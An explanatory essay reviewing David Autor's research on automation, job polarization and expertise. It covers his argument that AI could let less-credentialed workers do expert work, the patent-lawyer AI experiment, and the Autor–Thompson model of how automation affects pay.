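# David Autor's argument that AI can rebuild middle-class expertise jobs

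## How Autor explained earlier automation and the loss of middle-skill jobs

David Autor is a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how technology and globalization affect workers. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), he argued that artificial intelligence, if used well, could let workers without elite degrees take on some of the decisions now made by doctors, lawyers, programmers and professors. That could restore well-paid jobs in the middle of the American labor market. He called this "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable." The claim builds on an account of earlier automation that he and several coauthors had developed over two decades.

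### Tasks and expertise

Autor treats a job as a bundle of tasks, which are units of work such as taking vital signs or adding up a payroll. Machines usually take over some of these tasks, and what happens to the job depends on the tasks that remain. Autor calls a task routine if it follows explicit rules that a programmer can write as a conventional computer program. Bookkeeping arithmetic is routine in this sense, but cleaning a hotel room is not, even if it is dull.

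Expertise is the knowledge or competency a person needs to do a particular task. It earns extra pay only if it is both necessary for the result and scarce. Autor compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, who both make fast, life-or-death decisions to prevent collisions. Median pay in 2022 was $132,250 for controllers and $33,380 for crossing guards. Scarcity explains the gap, because controllers need years of education and apprenticeship, while most US states require no formal training for crossing guards. Most controllers could work as crossing guards, but the guards could not fill in as controllers. If controllers' skills became quick to learn, their extra pay would shrink even if just as many lives depended on their work.

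### Why automation left so many jobs

Farming employed 41 percent of the US workforce in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, largely because machines took over the work. Yet the share of Americans in paid employment rose over the century. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) set out to explain why.

Part of his answer is that most work needs several inputs, and improving one does not remove the need for the others. A machine that takes over some tasks therefore tends to raise the value of the tasks that remain. Autor borrowed this logic from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In that model, the product comes out right only if every step does. Suppose a process has ten steps, and each of the first nine succeeds 90 percent of the time. All nine succeed together only about 39 percent of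 the time, so careful work at the tenth step is often wasted on a product that is already ruined. If machines raise the success rate of each of the nine to 99 percent, all nine succeed about 91 percent of the time, and the same care at the tenth step is worth more than twice as much.

Autor argues that whether the worker at the tenth step gets any of that money depends on three things. The first is complementarity, which means the worker has to supply the tasks that the machine makes more productive. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator loses out. The second is how easily other people can enter the job. When US house prices rose, so many people became real estate brokers that their entry erased the whole average wage gain. The third is how customers' spending changes as the industry improves. Households have spent a growing share of income on health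 care as medicine improved, but a shrinking share on food as farming improved, and farm employment fell as a result.

Autor's best-known example, which he took from the economist James Bessen, is the bank teller. Banks introduced cash machines in the 1970s, and the number of machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. The number of tellers still grew, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although they declined as a share of all workers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers per branch, which fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. Banks, which deregulation had also freed to expand, then opened more branches, and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Two thirds as many tellers per branch in 1.4 times as many branches gives a little over nine tenths of the original number, so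 the new branches nearly offset the reduction in tellers at each one. The remaining tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling credit cards, loans and investments.

The bank teller example supports less optimism than it first seems to. Autor himself warned against treating it as typical, and his figures stop in 2010. From about then, as Vanguard's chief economist recounted in Fortune (2026), mobile banking removed the reason to visit a branch. The share of customers who called branches their main way of banking fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025, and teller employment fell too. Banking apps replaced the whole trip to the branch, while cash machines had automated only one task there. The argument from complementarity holds only if some human task remains in the chain, and it doesn't guarantee that one will.

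### Polanyi's paradox and the shrinking middle

For most of the computer era, people kept the tasks whose steps nobody could write down. To write a conventional program, someone has to work out every step in advance. But people break eggs, recognize a bird from a glimpse and write persuasive paragraphs without being able to state the rules they follow. Autor named this obstacle to automation Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell."

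The tasks that were hard to automate because of the paradox are at opposite ends of the pay scale. At the top are what Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called abstract tasks in 2003, which require problem-solving, intuition and persuasion and make up much of the work of managers and professionals. At the bottom are manual tasks, such as serving food, cleaning and caring for people at home, which require adaptability and the ability to see and talk. Routine tasks, such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory work, are mostly in the middle. As computing got cheaper, firms bought more of it and hired fewer clerks and production workers.

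Economists call the result job polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid jobs grow while the share of middle-paid jobs shrinks. The losses fell on middle-skill jobs, which need training beyond the basics but usually no four-year degree. In the United States, sales, office, production and operative jobs fell from 60 percent of employment in 1979 to 49 percent in 2007 and 46 percent in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, the share of middle-wage occupations fell in all 16 European countries for which Autor showed figures. He attributed only part of this to computers. Trade, offshoring, weaker unions and changes in the minimum wage also affected jobs in the same decades, and he thought it foolish to pick a single cause.

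Pay did not follow the same pattern as employment because it depended on the same factors that determined whether automation helped a worker. Professionals gained because computers cut the time they spent gathering information, demand for their services kept pace, and newcomers need five to ten years of training to compete with them. Janitors have none of these advantages, since computers do little for their productivity, people do not buy much more cleaning when it gets cheaper, and almost anyone can take the job.

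Many displaced clerks and production workers took low-paid service jobs, as did young people who in earlier decades would have gone into an office or a factory. Employers no longer needed the expertise they had, or would have acquired, which left them with only the skills most adults have. Rising incomes increased the demand for services, but the supply of workers also rose and held pay down. Between 1999 and 2007, low-paid service employment grew faster than any other category, while wages in the lowest-paid occupations generally fell. Autor called the link between the two his "strong hunch," which seems about right. The timing fits, and wages in these jobs had risen in the very tight labor market of the 1990s, but timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

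Autor did not expect the number of middle-skill jobs to keep shrinking indefinitely. Many of these jobs, he argued, combine technical tasks with dealing with people, adapting and solving problems, so an employer cannot automate the technical tasks and give the rest to a low-skilled worker without a substantial drop in quality. His examples were radiology technicians, phlebotomists, electricians and plumbers. He also mentioned nurse practitioners, who diagnose and prescribe in place of physicians, which foreshadows his later argument about AI. But he thought the outcome depended on whether American schools and training programs could produce enough such workers.

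Growth in high-skilled employment slowed after 2000, which did not fit this account well. Autor doubted that the cause was machines starting to do professional work, because firms replacing professionals with computers should have been buying more computers. Investment in information technology was only 3.5 percent of GDP in early 2014, a level last seen in 1995.

### Artisans, mass experts and elite experts

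In the 2024 essay, Autor retold this history over a longer span and focused on expertise rather than tasks. Before the Industrial Revolution, artisans made goods by hand. They needed both procedural skill, meaning the practiced steps, and the judgment to adapt those steps to each case. A blacksmith who made two muskets from one design filed each part to fit its own gun, so the parts were not interchangeable. Factories broke this work into simple steps and destroyed the market for artisans' work. Early factory work required little expertise and paid very badly, and five decades passed before working-class living standards began to rise.

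As machinery grew more complex, employers needed what Autor calls mass expertise. Machinists, electricians, typists, bookkeepers and telephone operators had to master tools and follow exacting rules. This often required literacy and numeracy, and American high schools were by then producing graduates with both. A new middle class emerged from this work, but the work left little room for discretion. The management theorist Frederick Winslow Taylor wanted each workman to receive complete written instructions for the day. Work that can be specified this fully can also be programmed, and computers eventually did it more cheaply.

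Elite experts, by contrast, benefited from computers. Like the old artisans, doctors, lawyers and engineers combine procedure with judgment, and computers took over only the procedure. Easier access to information made their judgment more valuable, and the earnings of people with graduate degrees rose steeply.

### Where new jobs came from

As people lost some tasks, new job specialties that call for new expertise also appeared. Autor, Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller (2024) tried to measure these in *New Frontiers*. They compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles to find the new ones. They also matched the text of US patents to occupations, to separate inventions that take over a worker's tasks (automation) from inventions that extend what an occupation can produce (augmentation). They estimated that roughly 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in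 job titles added since 1940, such as wind turbine technician and sommelier.

Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work appeared in middle-paid factory and office occupations. After 1980, it appeared in the professions for college graduates and mostly in low-paid personal and health services for people without a degree. Firms also automated existing tasks in middle-paid occupations, and few new specialties replaced them.

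Autor and colleagues also found that augmenting inventions raise employment in an occupation and automating ones reduce it. After 1980, the job losses from automation grew while the gains from augmentation did not. MIT News reported this as evidence that technology has replaced more US jobs than it has created since 1980. The researchers were more cautious, saying their measures were too new to support definitive conclusions about whether automation had sped up.

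The later study, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), uses better data. It matches people's own descriptions of their jobs, taken from census forms in 1940 and 1950 and a large government survey in 2011–2023, to the list of new titles. In the recent data, 18.3 percent of workers held jobs introduced since 1970. This direct count also revealed a flaw in the older method, which assumes that if 5 percent of the titles in an occupation are new, then 5 percent of its workers hold them. For the recent period, that assumption implies that about one worker in three does new work, when the true figure is closer to one in five. The 60 percent estimate relies on the same assumption and is probably too high, though the error may be smaller for titles that have had decades to attract workers.

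New work pays better. Among people with similar backgrounds in the same detailed occupation, industry and county, those in new work earned 1.8 log points more (about 1.8 percent). The premium was 3.8 log points for new work linked to new technology and 1.0 for other new work. It also depends heavily on the age of the job title. Titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 paid 4.7 log points more than work that already existed in 1970, while those from the 1970s paid slightly less. This fits Autor's definition of expertise, since a new skill is scarce until other people learn it. Some of the premium may still reflect the kind of person who moves into new work, but people who had held new work in 1940 earned a little more in 1950 even after Autor and colleagues accounted for their 1940 wages.

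During the Second World War, the US government financed large factories in some counties. By 1950, the share of employment in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in comparable ones, with no difference in 1940. The effect is modest against a national share of about 7 percent, but it is evidence that a society can use public investment to create work that demands new expertise.

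### Machines that learn from examples

In 2015 Autor had already described a way around Polanyi's paradox. Engineers who cannot state the rules for a task can give a machine many examples and let it infer them. For example, a programmer who defines a chair by its legs, seat and back will miss some chairs, and a looser definition will include some small tables. A machine can instead learn to recognize chairs from labeled pictures, without a definition. But Autor found the tools of the day "inconsistent." IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* but had also answered "Toronto" in the category of US cities. He regarded such systems as prototypes, and his forecast for middle-skill jobs assumed that flexibility, judgment and common sense would remain very hard to automate.

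By 2024 Autor's assessment had changed, and he described AI as "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge." (He added that it could not be trusted with facts and numbers, which was truer of early-2024 systems than of later ones.) In his earlier account, the paradox kept a human in the middle-skill job, because no machine could do the part that called for adaptability, and it kept the judgment of doctors and lawyers scarce. Once a machine can learn judgment from examples, neither protection holds in the same way. The technician's job is more exposed than it looked in 2015. The professional's hold on expert decisions is also more exposed, and Autor sees room there for AI to widen access to expert work.

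## The 2024 argument that AI can let more workers do expert work

A machine that has learned judgment from examples could replace an expert, or it could help someone less expert do part of the expert's work. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, the working-paper version of his essay, made the case for help. The argument has four steps:

1. Computers made information cheap and so raised the value of professionals' decisions.
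2. AI can support the decision itself, by guiding a worker in real time and warning of mistakes.
3. Workers who already have some relevant training could therefore take on part of the high-stakes work now reserved for these professionals.
4. This would improve jobs for people without college degrees, reduce earnings inequality, and lower the price of health care, legal help and education.

On prices, Autor cites the Federal Reserve economists Emily Dohrman and Bruce Fallick. They estimated that over four decades the price of health care rose by around 200 percent relative to US household incomes, and the price of education by around 600 percent. Autor blames part of the increase on the cost of employing experts, who are expensive because they are scarce. If more people can do the work, the price should fall. (So should the extra pay that scarcity brings, which makes it harder to promise cheap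 services and well-paid jobs together.)

Autor was not worried about a general lack of jobs. He argued that rich countries are aging and will run out of workers before they run out of jobs, and that people would probably buy more health care, education and software if these cost less. But he expected many individuals to lose out, because workers whose expertise AI makes obsolete are unlikely to have the expertise it makes valuable.

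### The fuse box

The third step depends heavily on "relevant training", which Autor explains with an imaginary weekend project. He has never touched electrical pliers, but he wants to replace the fuse box in his 19th-century home with a modern circuit breaker panel, and he finds a YouTube video that demonstrates the job. Partway through, he discovers that his fuse box is not quite like the one in the video. Now he risks a shock or a fire whether he carries on or turns back. An electrician could have used the same video safely, because electricians know how to handle high-voltage circuits and can work out what to do when the job departs from the instructions.

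Autor applies the same reasoning to medicine. An experienced medical worker could plausibly learn to use a new type of catheter with guidance from AI. An untrained adult might also manage it, but only if nothing unexpected happened.

One weakness of the analogy is that a person can show an AI system a photograph of their own fuse box wiring and ask what to do next, which they can't do with a video. Autor grants that AI is more than YouTube for professionals, but he doesn't explore the implications. How much training a worker needs depends on how well the AI handles unusual cases, so workers could need less training as AI improves. In some tasks, neither the training nor the worker might be needed.

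### Nurse practitioners

Autor's main precedent is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients, order and interpret tests, and prescribe medication, which only physicians used to do. Employment of nurse practitioners in the United States rose from 81,000 in 2011 to about 224,000 in 2022, when their median pay was $125,900. By 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put their number above 300,000 and their median pay at about $129,000.

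The nurse practitioner occupation began in the early 1960s, when a group of nurses and doctors saw that primary care physicians were getting scarce and that hospitals and clinics were underusing registered nurses. They had to create training programs and a certification system, and change scope-of-practice rules, which set out what each health profession may legally do. The American Medical Association long resisted these rule changes. Autor says technology played a supporting role, with electronic patient records helping nurse practitioners make faster and better decisions.

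The nurse practitioner example is good evidence that high-stakes work can move to people with less training than the profession that used to monopolize it. It is weaker evidence for Autor's claim about AI, because the change happened without AI and depended mainly on schools and law. A tool that makes such a change technically possible may achieve little where the law still forbids it. Nurse practitioners are also far from the middle of the labor market. In 2022 they earned nearly as much as air traffic controllers, Autor's example of workers with scarce expertise, and he himself calls nurse practitioners "elite decision-makers". He most wants to help the 60 percent of adults without a bachelor's degree, so an occupation they could enter would be a closer precedent.

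Researchers also disagree about how well the transfer worked for patients. David Chan and Yiqun Chen, in *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), compared nurse practitioners with physicians in the emergency departments of the US veterans' health system. On average, nurse practitioners used more resources and their patients did worse, but in 38 percent of randomly chosen pairs the nurse practitioner performed better than the physician. Mary Mundinger and colleagues, in *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians* (2000), randomly assigned 1,316 primary care patients to a nurse practitioner or a physician and found no significant difference in their health six months later. The results could both be right, because emergency departments probably see more cases that depart from the instructions, and Autor's argument implies that extra training matters most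 in those cases.

### The early experiments

As direct evidence about AI, Autor cited four papers from 2023. All of them tested tools that are now several generations old.

Sida Peng and colleagues found that programmers given GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, completed a set task about 56 percent faster than programmers without it. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave ChatGPT to half of a group of marketers, consultants, managers and other professionals for writing tasks. Time on the task fell by 40 percent, and quality improved most among the weakest writers, who with ChatGPT were about as good as the median writer without it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer support agents were roughly 14 percent more productive when an AI tool suggested replies. Novices gained the most, reaching the level of experienced agents in three months instead of ten.

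In radiology, by contrast, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that AI assistance did not improve diagnoses on average, although the AI's predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two thirds of the radiologists. The radiologists often overrode the AI's confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. Autor concluded that doctors need training in how to use such tools, and he called the study an exception that "arguably proves the rule." The result seems more troublesome for his argument than that, because radiology is the closest of the four settings to the high-stakes judgment he is writing about, and the radiologists already had extensive foundational training.

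These experiments compared stronger and weaker people doing the same work, and none put a less-trained worker into a more-trained worker's job. They also mostly measured what people produced while using the tool, so a novice whose output improved might have learned something or only passed on what the AI wrote.

### The patent lawyer experiment

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities separately by following 133 US patent lawyers at 11 firms for three months. Patent drafting suits the question because small wording choices have large effects. A patent's claims define what the inventor can stop others from copying, and a careless "must" or "essential" can narrow that protection. Lawyers normally learn this through years of supervised practice.

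Park (2026) describes the experiment's design in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean summary of the paper. The researchers invited 24 firms that regularly draft patents for Google, and 11 joined. They randomly assigned lawyers within each firm, balanced by experience, with 90 getting an AI tool and 43 in a control group. The tool, InFlow, was an unreleased Google Labs product that could rewrite passages, suggest new text, comment on drafts and find inconsistencies. The control group used its usual legal software and got InFlow after the study.

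Everyone drafted part of a patent from an inventor's notes and drawings after about 10 days, and did so again for a harder invention after about 90. The AI group could use InFlow for both drafts. At 90 days everyone also corrected a patent draft full of errors and listed its strengths and weaknesses, all without AI. Two attorneys from an outside firm, who didn't know who had used AI, scored each submission from 1 to 5 on enforceability, accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity," which means wording the claims as broadly as the patent office's rules allow.

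The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. Here, a gain of 0.34 SD is a rise of about 10 percentile points.

| Test | Finished (control / AI group) | Difference for the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Draft at 10 days, with the tool | 35 / 70 | +0.34 SD |
| Draft at 90 days, with the tool | 31 / 67 | +0.38 SD |
| Review at 90 days, no AI for anyone | 29 / 62 | Seniors +0.45 SD, juniors no average gain |

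Senior lawyers here are those with at least seven years' experience. Dolan (2026) reported in *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* that juniors made the largest gains in drafting. On the review, juniors who had used the tool for three months did no better on average than juniors who had not. The scores of those who had used it also varied more, with more high scores and more low ones, according to *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research blog post by Autor and his coauthor Tanya Rodchenko.

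*The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Autor's summary of the result, that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer." The juniors' drafts moved closer to the seniors' with the tool, but the seniors pulled further ahead when it was taken away. Autor thinks this happened because the seniors already had the mental models they needed to learn from the tool.

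The evidence for the equalizer is better than the evidence for the disequalizer. About a third of the lawyers dropped out before the review, in similar proportions from both groups, which left 91. Only 24 of these were juniors, and only 7 of the juniors were in the control group. If scores vary by about 1 SD, comparing 17 people with 7 gives a standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance) of about 0.45 SD. That is as large as the entire gain among seniors, so the experiment could easily have missed it if juniors had learned just as much. The senior result is firmer but still imprecise, with 45 lawyers using AI and 22 without it, for a standard error of roughly 0.26 SD. These are rough calculations, and adjusting for firm and experience could reduce the standard errors somewhat, but the junior control group would still be small.

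The original plan for the trial, publicly registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 lawyers and included a review task in both rounds. The finished study had a review task only at the end, so it can compare lawyers who had AI with lawyers who did not, but it can't show whether any particular junior got better or worse over the three months.

Google conducted the experiment, paid its direct costs, supplied the tool and employs all six of Autor's coauthors. The registration gives "Google product user acquisition goals" as one reason for making the AI group twice the size of the control group. Google described the paper to Lichtenberg as independent research that Autor did as part of his fellowship at the company. Blind grading by outsiders provides some protection against bias, and Google had little to gain from the finding about juniors,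 but the drafting gains deserve a bit more caution. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that the experiment tested one custom tool and that three months is too short to establish effects on a career.

The result gives mixed support to Autor's larger argument. It fits the fuse-box example, since the people with the strongest foundation seem to have gained the most from the tool. But the workers he hopes to help have a weaker foundation than even the junior lawyers, who belong to an elite profession. It also matters that the unaided test was a search for errors, because a worker who produces good drafts with AI but is no better at finding their errors still needs an expert to check the work. This limits how much of the expert's job an employer can hand over. Unaided skill would matter less if the tool were always available and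 rarely wrong, just as few people worry that accountants have lost the ability to add long columns by hand.

### Whether using AI builds skill

Other experiments on learning have had mixed results. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practiced writing with an AI tool improved more than people who practiced without one, even though they spent less time and typed less. In a second experiment, the AI group again did better than people who practiced on their own, but no better than people who saw an AI-written cover letter that they could not edit. The benefit apparently came from seeing a good example. This is encouraging for tasks where a learner can tell what makes an example good by reading it, which is probably true of a cover letter and much less true of a patent claim.

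Emma Wiles and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (2024), had less encouraging results. In their experiment with 573 consultants, AI let people do technical work outside their own field, but the gains disappeared when they lost access to it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster at the work, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts learned more than those who had it write the code. Similar differences in how the junior lawyers used AI might explain why their scores spread out, although nobody has shown this.

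Experience does not always protect people either. Scientific American presented a study of Polish endoscopists, doctors who look inside the body with a flexible probe, as a sign of how quickly AI tools can erode skills. The endoscopists were trained specialists, like the senior lawyers who seem to have gained. One possible reason is that the lawyers had to evaluate and rewrite the tool's output, while an endoscopist can come to rely on an alert.

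Some critics think the greater danger is to the supply of future experts. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's senior professionals developed their judgment by working through cases unaided, making mistakes and being corrected. They got much of that practice from junior tasks, such as first drafts and memos, and AI can now do many of these. A memo written with AI can look the same as one written without it, so a manager may not notice that the junior has learned less. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a reply to Autor, accepts his view that high-level judgment will stay valuable but warns that AI will undermine how people acquire it. The patent study bears on how much juniors learn if firms keep hiring them, but it did not address whether firms will do so.

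Autor has conceded a good part of this. In 2024 he had already written that professionals develop judgment through years of supervised practice, but he did not say where they would get that practice once AI did the beginners' work. After the experiment he told Lichtenberg that the results "challenge the idea of AI being an automatic skill equalizer," and he warned young professionals about an "illusion of competence." He and his coauthors recommend measuring what people can do without AI separately from what they produce with it. This is sensible advice, but measurement only reveals the problem. Someone still has to pay for beginners to practice on work that AI could do faster, and a firm that pays may lose the trained lawyer to a competitor.

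## The model with Neil Thompson and what it implies for pay

If AI lets more people do expert work, those people will compete with the existing experts, and the work may stop paying well. Autor's most directly relevant research is a model he built with Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT. In *Expertise* (2025), they asked whether automating part of a job raises or lowers the value of the rest. They conclude that automating the easier tasks makes a job harder to enter and better paid, while automating the expert tasks makes it easier to enter and worse paid.

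Their main example is a pair of clerical jobs. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, and computers took over much of this. The work that remained was largely problem-solving that requires specialized knowledge. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices, and computers took over much of that too. But there the remaining work was mostly counting, stocking and weighing, which most adults can learn quickly. A theory that looks only at how many tasks computers took over would predict similar results for both jobs. The figures that Autor and Thompson give, with pay in inflation-adjusted dollars, show opposite ones:

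| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks, employment | 0.538 million | 1.48 million |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks started out earning slightly more than accounting clerks and ended up earning about a third less.

### How the model works

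The model ranks all tasks and workers on a single scale of expertise. A worker with expertise e can do task t only if e ≥ t. More expert workers can therefore do less expert workers' jobs, but not the other way round, as with the air traffic controllers and the crossing guards.

Each occupation has a position φ (phi) between 0 and 1, which marks its hardest task. It contains expert tasks running from 0 up to φ. It also contains generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, which in the model anyone can do and machines cannot. The quantity of generic tasks is θ(1 − φ), where θ (theta) is a fixed number greater than 1, so more expert occupations contain fewer of them. The total quantity of tasks is

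T = φ + θ(1 − φ).

The model depends mainly on the assumption that tasks are bundled. Each worker in an occupation has to do all of its tasks that machines have not taken over, and a worker who cannot do one of them produces nothing. So only people who can do the hardest remaining task can do the job. Autor and Thompson do not model why tasks are bundled, but they point to the difficulty of handing work over. For example, professionals file their own travel receipts because only the traveler knows what each expense was for.

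Automation has reached level I when machines can do every expert task from 0 to I. Firms then use machines for all of these tasks, and nobody needs the expertise for them any more. The share of an occupation's tasks that machines do, which is also the share of its income that goes to capital, is

α = min(φ, I) / T.

The minimum is there because an occupation has no tasks above φ for machines to take over.

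As an illustration, suppose that θ = 2 and that I rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The last row uses the model's assumption that workers are spread evenly along the scale.

| | More expert occupation (φ = 0.8) | Less expert occupation (φ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Total tasks, T | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Machines' share α, before and after | 0.25, then 0.42 | 0.19, then 0.25 |
| Expertise needed to enter, before and after | 0.8, then 0.8 | 0.4, then none |
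| Workers who qualify, before and after | 20%, then 20% | 60%, then 100% |

In the more expert occupation, machines do more of the supporting work, so each worker produces more while the same barrier to entry keeps others out, and pay rises. In the less expert occupation, machines have taken over every expert task, so anyone can do the remaining work. New workers enter until pay falls to the level of all other inexpert jobs. In the model, pay in this occupation rises as I approaches 0.4, then drops suddenly when I reaches it.

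With the same numbers, workers with expertise above 0.5 gain because their expertise is still scarce. Those below 0.3, who were already in inexpert jobs, gain somewhat because pay in those jobs rises as the economy becomes more productive. But workers between 0.3 and 0.5, a fifth of the workforce, lose the extra pay that their expertise used to earn. This is close to Autor's account of what happened to clerks and production workers. He and Thompson describe automation as "always output-increasing in the model but never Pareto-improving," meaning that it always raises total output but always leaves someone worse off.

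### Forty years of job descriptions

To test the model, Autor and Thompson compared US government descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations. They used a language model to match tasks by meaning rather than wording, then identified which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. File clerks, for instance, lost the task of operating a keypunch machine and gained the task of entering data into computer systems.

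Autor and Thompson measured the expertise of a task from the words in its description. A word counts as expert if it is rare and tends to appear in one field. "Elasticity" qualifies because it appears mostly in economics, but "pernicious," though also rare, doesn't because it appears in many fields. The measure predicts pay fairly well. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 log points more in 2018. But it gets some jobs wrong. Dental assistants score well above electricians, who earn about two thirds more, and some executives score too low because their official tasks are described in vague terms such as "improve efficiency."

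Pay and employment moved in the directions the model predicts. When changes in an occupation's tasks raised its average expertise by 0.1 standard deviations over a decade, its pay rose by an estimated 1.8 log points relative to other occupations, and its employment fell by an estimated 5.1 log points. (The coefficients for a full standard deviation are 0.175 for pay and −0.510 for employment, with standard errors of 0.047 and 0.199.) A 10 percent increase in the number of tasks, however, was associated with increases in both pay and employment, of about 3 and 14 log points. This makes sense if extra tasks raise demand for an occupation's workers, while higher expertise requirements shrink the supply of qualified workers.

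These are correlations, and many things change an occupation over forty years. So Autor and Thompson also looked at a change with a known cause, the computerization of routine tasks. About two thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with a sixth of the new ones. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks had disappeared. In occupations with a predicted gain in expertise of one standard deviation, pay grew about 5 log points faster per decade (0.053, standard error 0.009).

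The employment results in this second test are weaker. Across all the occupations tested, predicted expertise had essentially no relationship with employment (−0.016, with a standard error of 0.040). A clear negative relationship (−0.163) appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations in which employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They acknowledge that these cases run counter to the model, which assumes that every job contains some generic work that machines cannot do. It seems right to show both results, but machines took over the four dropped occupations almost completely, which is the outcome that people who worry about AI have in mind. The test also excludes bank tellers, because all of their 1977 tasks counted as routine and removing those would have left nothing to measure.

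The results have other limits when applied to AI. All the effects are relative to other occupations, so a predicted fall in pay may only mean that pay grows more slowly than elsewhere. The employment prediction also assumes that customers buy a lot more of what an occupation produces when it gets cheaper. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks could have fallen because firms needed only so much bookkeeping. The rise in the clerks' pay fits the scarcity explanation better, although average pay would also have risen if the least skilled clerks left first.

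The data are also averages for whole occupations. When average pay falls, existing workers may be earning less, or newcomers may be earning less than the workers they joined. Autor and Thompson found signs of both but could not measure them precisely enough to tell them apart. The claim that existing workers lose therefore comes more from the model than from the evidence.

### Wider access and good pay

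The model is a problem for any simple version of the 2024 argument, in which AI opens expert work to more people and the new jobs pay well. Autor and Thompson state that when automation removes the need for a kind of expertise, it raises the pay of people who enter the occupation and lowers the pay of those already in it. They mention in closing that the framework also applies to AI, but they don't work out what it means for rebuilding the middle class.

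In an invented example, 100 experts earn $180,000 each, and AI lets another 100 people, who now earn $50,000 each, do the same work equally well after some training. Pay for the work settles at $100,000. The newcomers' income doubles, the labor cost of the service falls by 44 percent, and each original expert loses $80,000 a year. This is roughly the future Autor hopes for, with middle-class jobs and cheaper services, but much of the money for it comes from the original experts' lost pay.

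This outcome requires customers to buy twice as much of the service at the lower price, and so to spend slightly more in total ($20 million instead of $18 million). That may be true of legal help, which many people now go without, but it is less obvious for a service that people already buy when they need it. Pay must also stop falling at $100,000, which happens only if the remaining work still takes training that most people lack. If anyone could do the work with the tool, people would keep entering until it paid no better than the $50,000 jobs they had left.

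So the training that keeps the work safe in Autor's fuse-box story also keeps pay up in the model. Nurse practitioners are well paid partly because training and licensing requirements still limit who can become one. Better AI therefore does not always help rebuild middle-class work. As the tools get better at guiding people with little training, access widens and services get cheaper, but at some point the jobs stop being middle-class.

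Autor's hope depends on the barrier to an occupation falling partway, say from 0.8 to 0.6. The worked example has no case quite like this. In it, machines start with the easiest expert tasks and move up, so the barrier either stays where it is or disappears. A partial fall could happen if AI took over the hardest tasks first, and Autor and Thompson note that the general structure of their model allows any order. Pay would then presumably settle near that of other jobs that require 0.6, below what the experts earned before but above the pay for inexpert work.

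### A model in which AI makes tasks easier

In the expertise model, either the machine or the worker does a task. The 2024 argument is mostly about tools that help less expert workers do the task. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, included this possibility, which they call simplification, in a model of the US labor market. They used a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay and how people learn on the job. They had language models rate how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each task, and simulated slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

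In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent. The 90–10 ratio, which compares pay near the top with pay near the bottom, falls by 24 percent. It falls by 13 percent with slow progress and 33 percent with rapid progress. Simplification causes the narrowing, and without it inequality would rise slightly. The occupations that add the most workers are often those in which relative pay falls the most, much as Autor and Thompson found for the computer era.

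This is a milder trade-off, because productivity grows enough that even workers at the 99th percentile neither gain nor lose much. But it assumes that everyone adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt included the cost of adopting it, which is highest for less skilled workers, the 90–10 ratio still fell by 15 percent, but the average wage gain shrank from 28 percent to 0.3 percent. With an average gain that small, losses for some workers must nearly cancel the gains for others. In the model, simplifying tasks also leaves people less skilled, because they learn by doing tasks that stretch them. On balance, simplification lowers average wages by about 3 percent.

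The simulation shows how much depends on simplification, but it cannot show that AI actually simplifies work this way. The evidence for that comes mainly from experiments like the early ones Autor cited. Some details also depend on modeling choices. Math was the only skill that gained value in an earlier version of the paper, Althoff and Reichardt (2025), but every skill loses value in the later version.

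### Pay and hiring since ChatGPT

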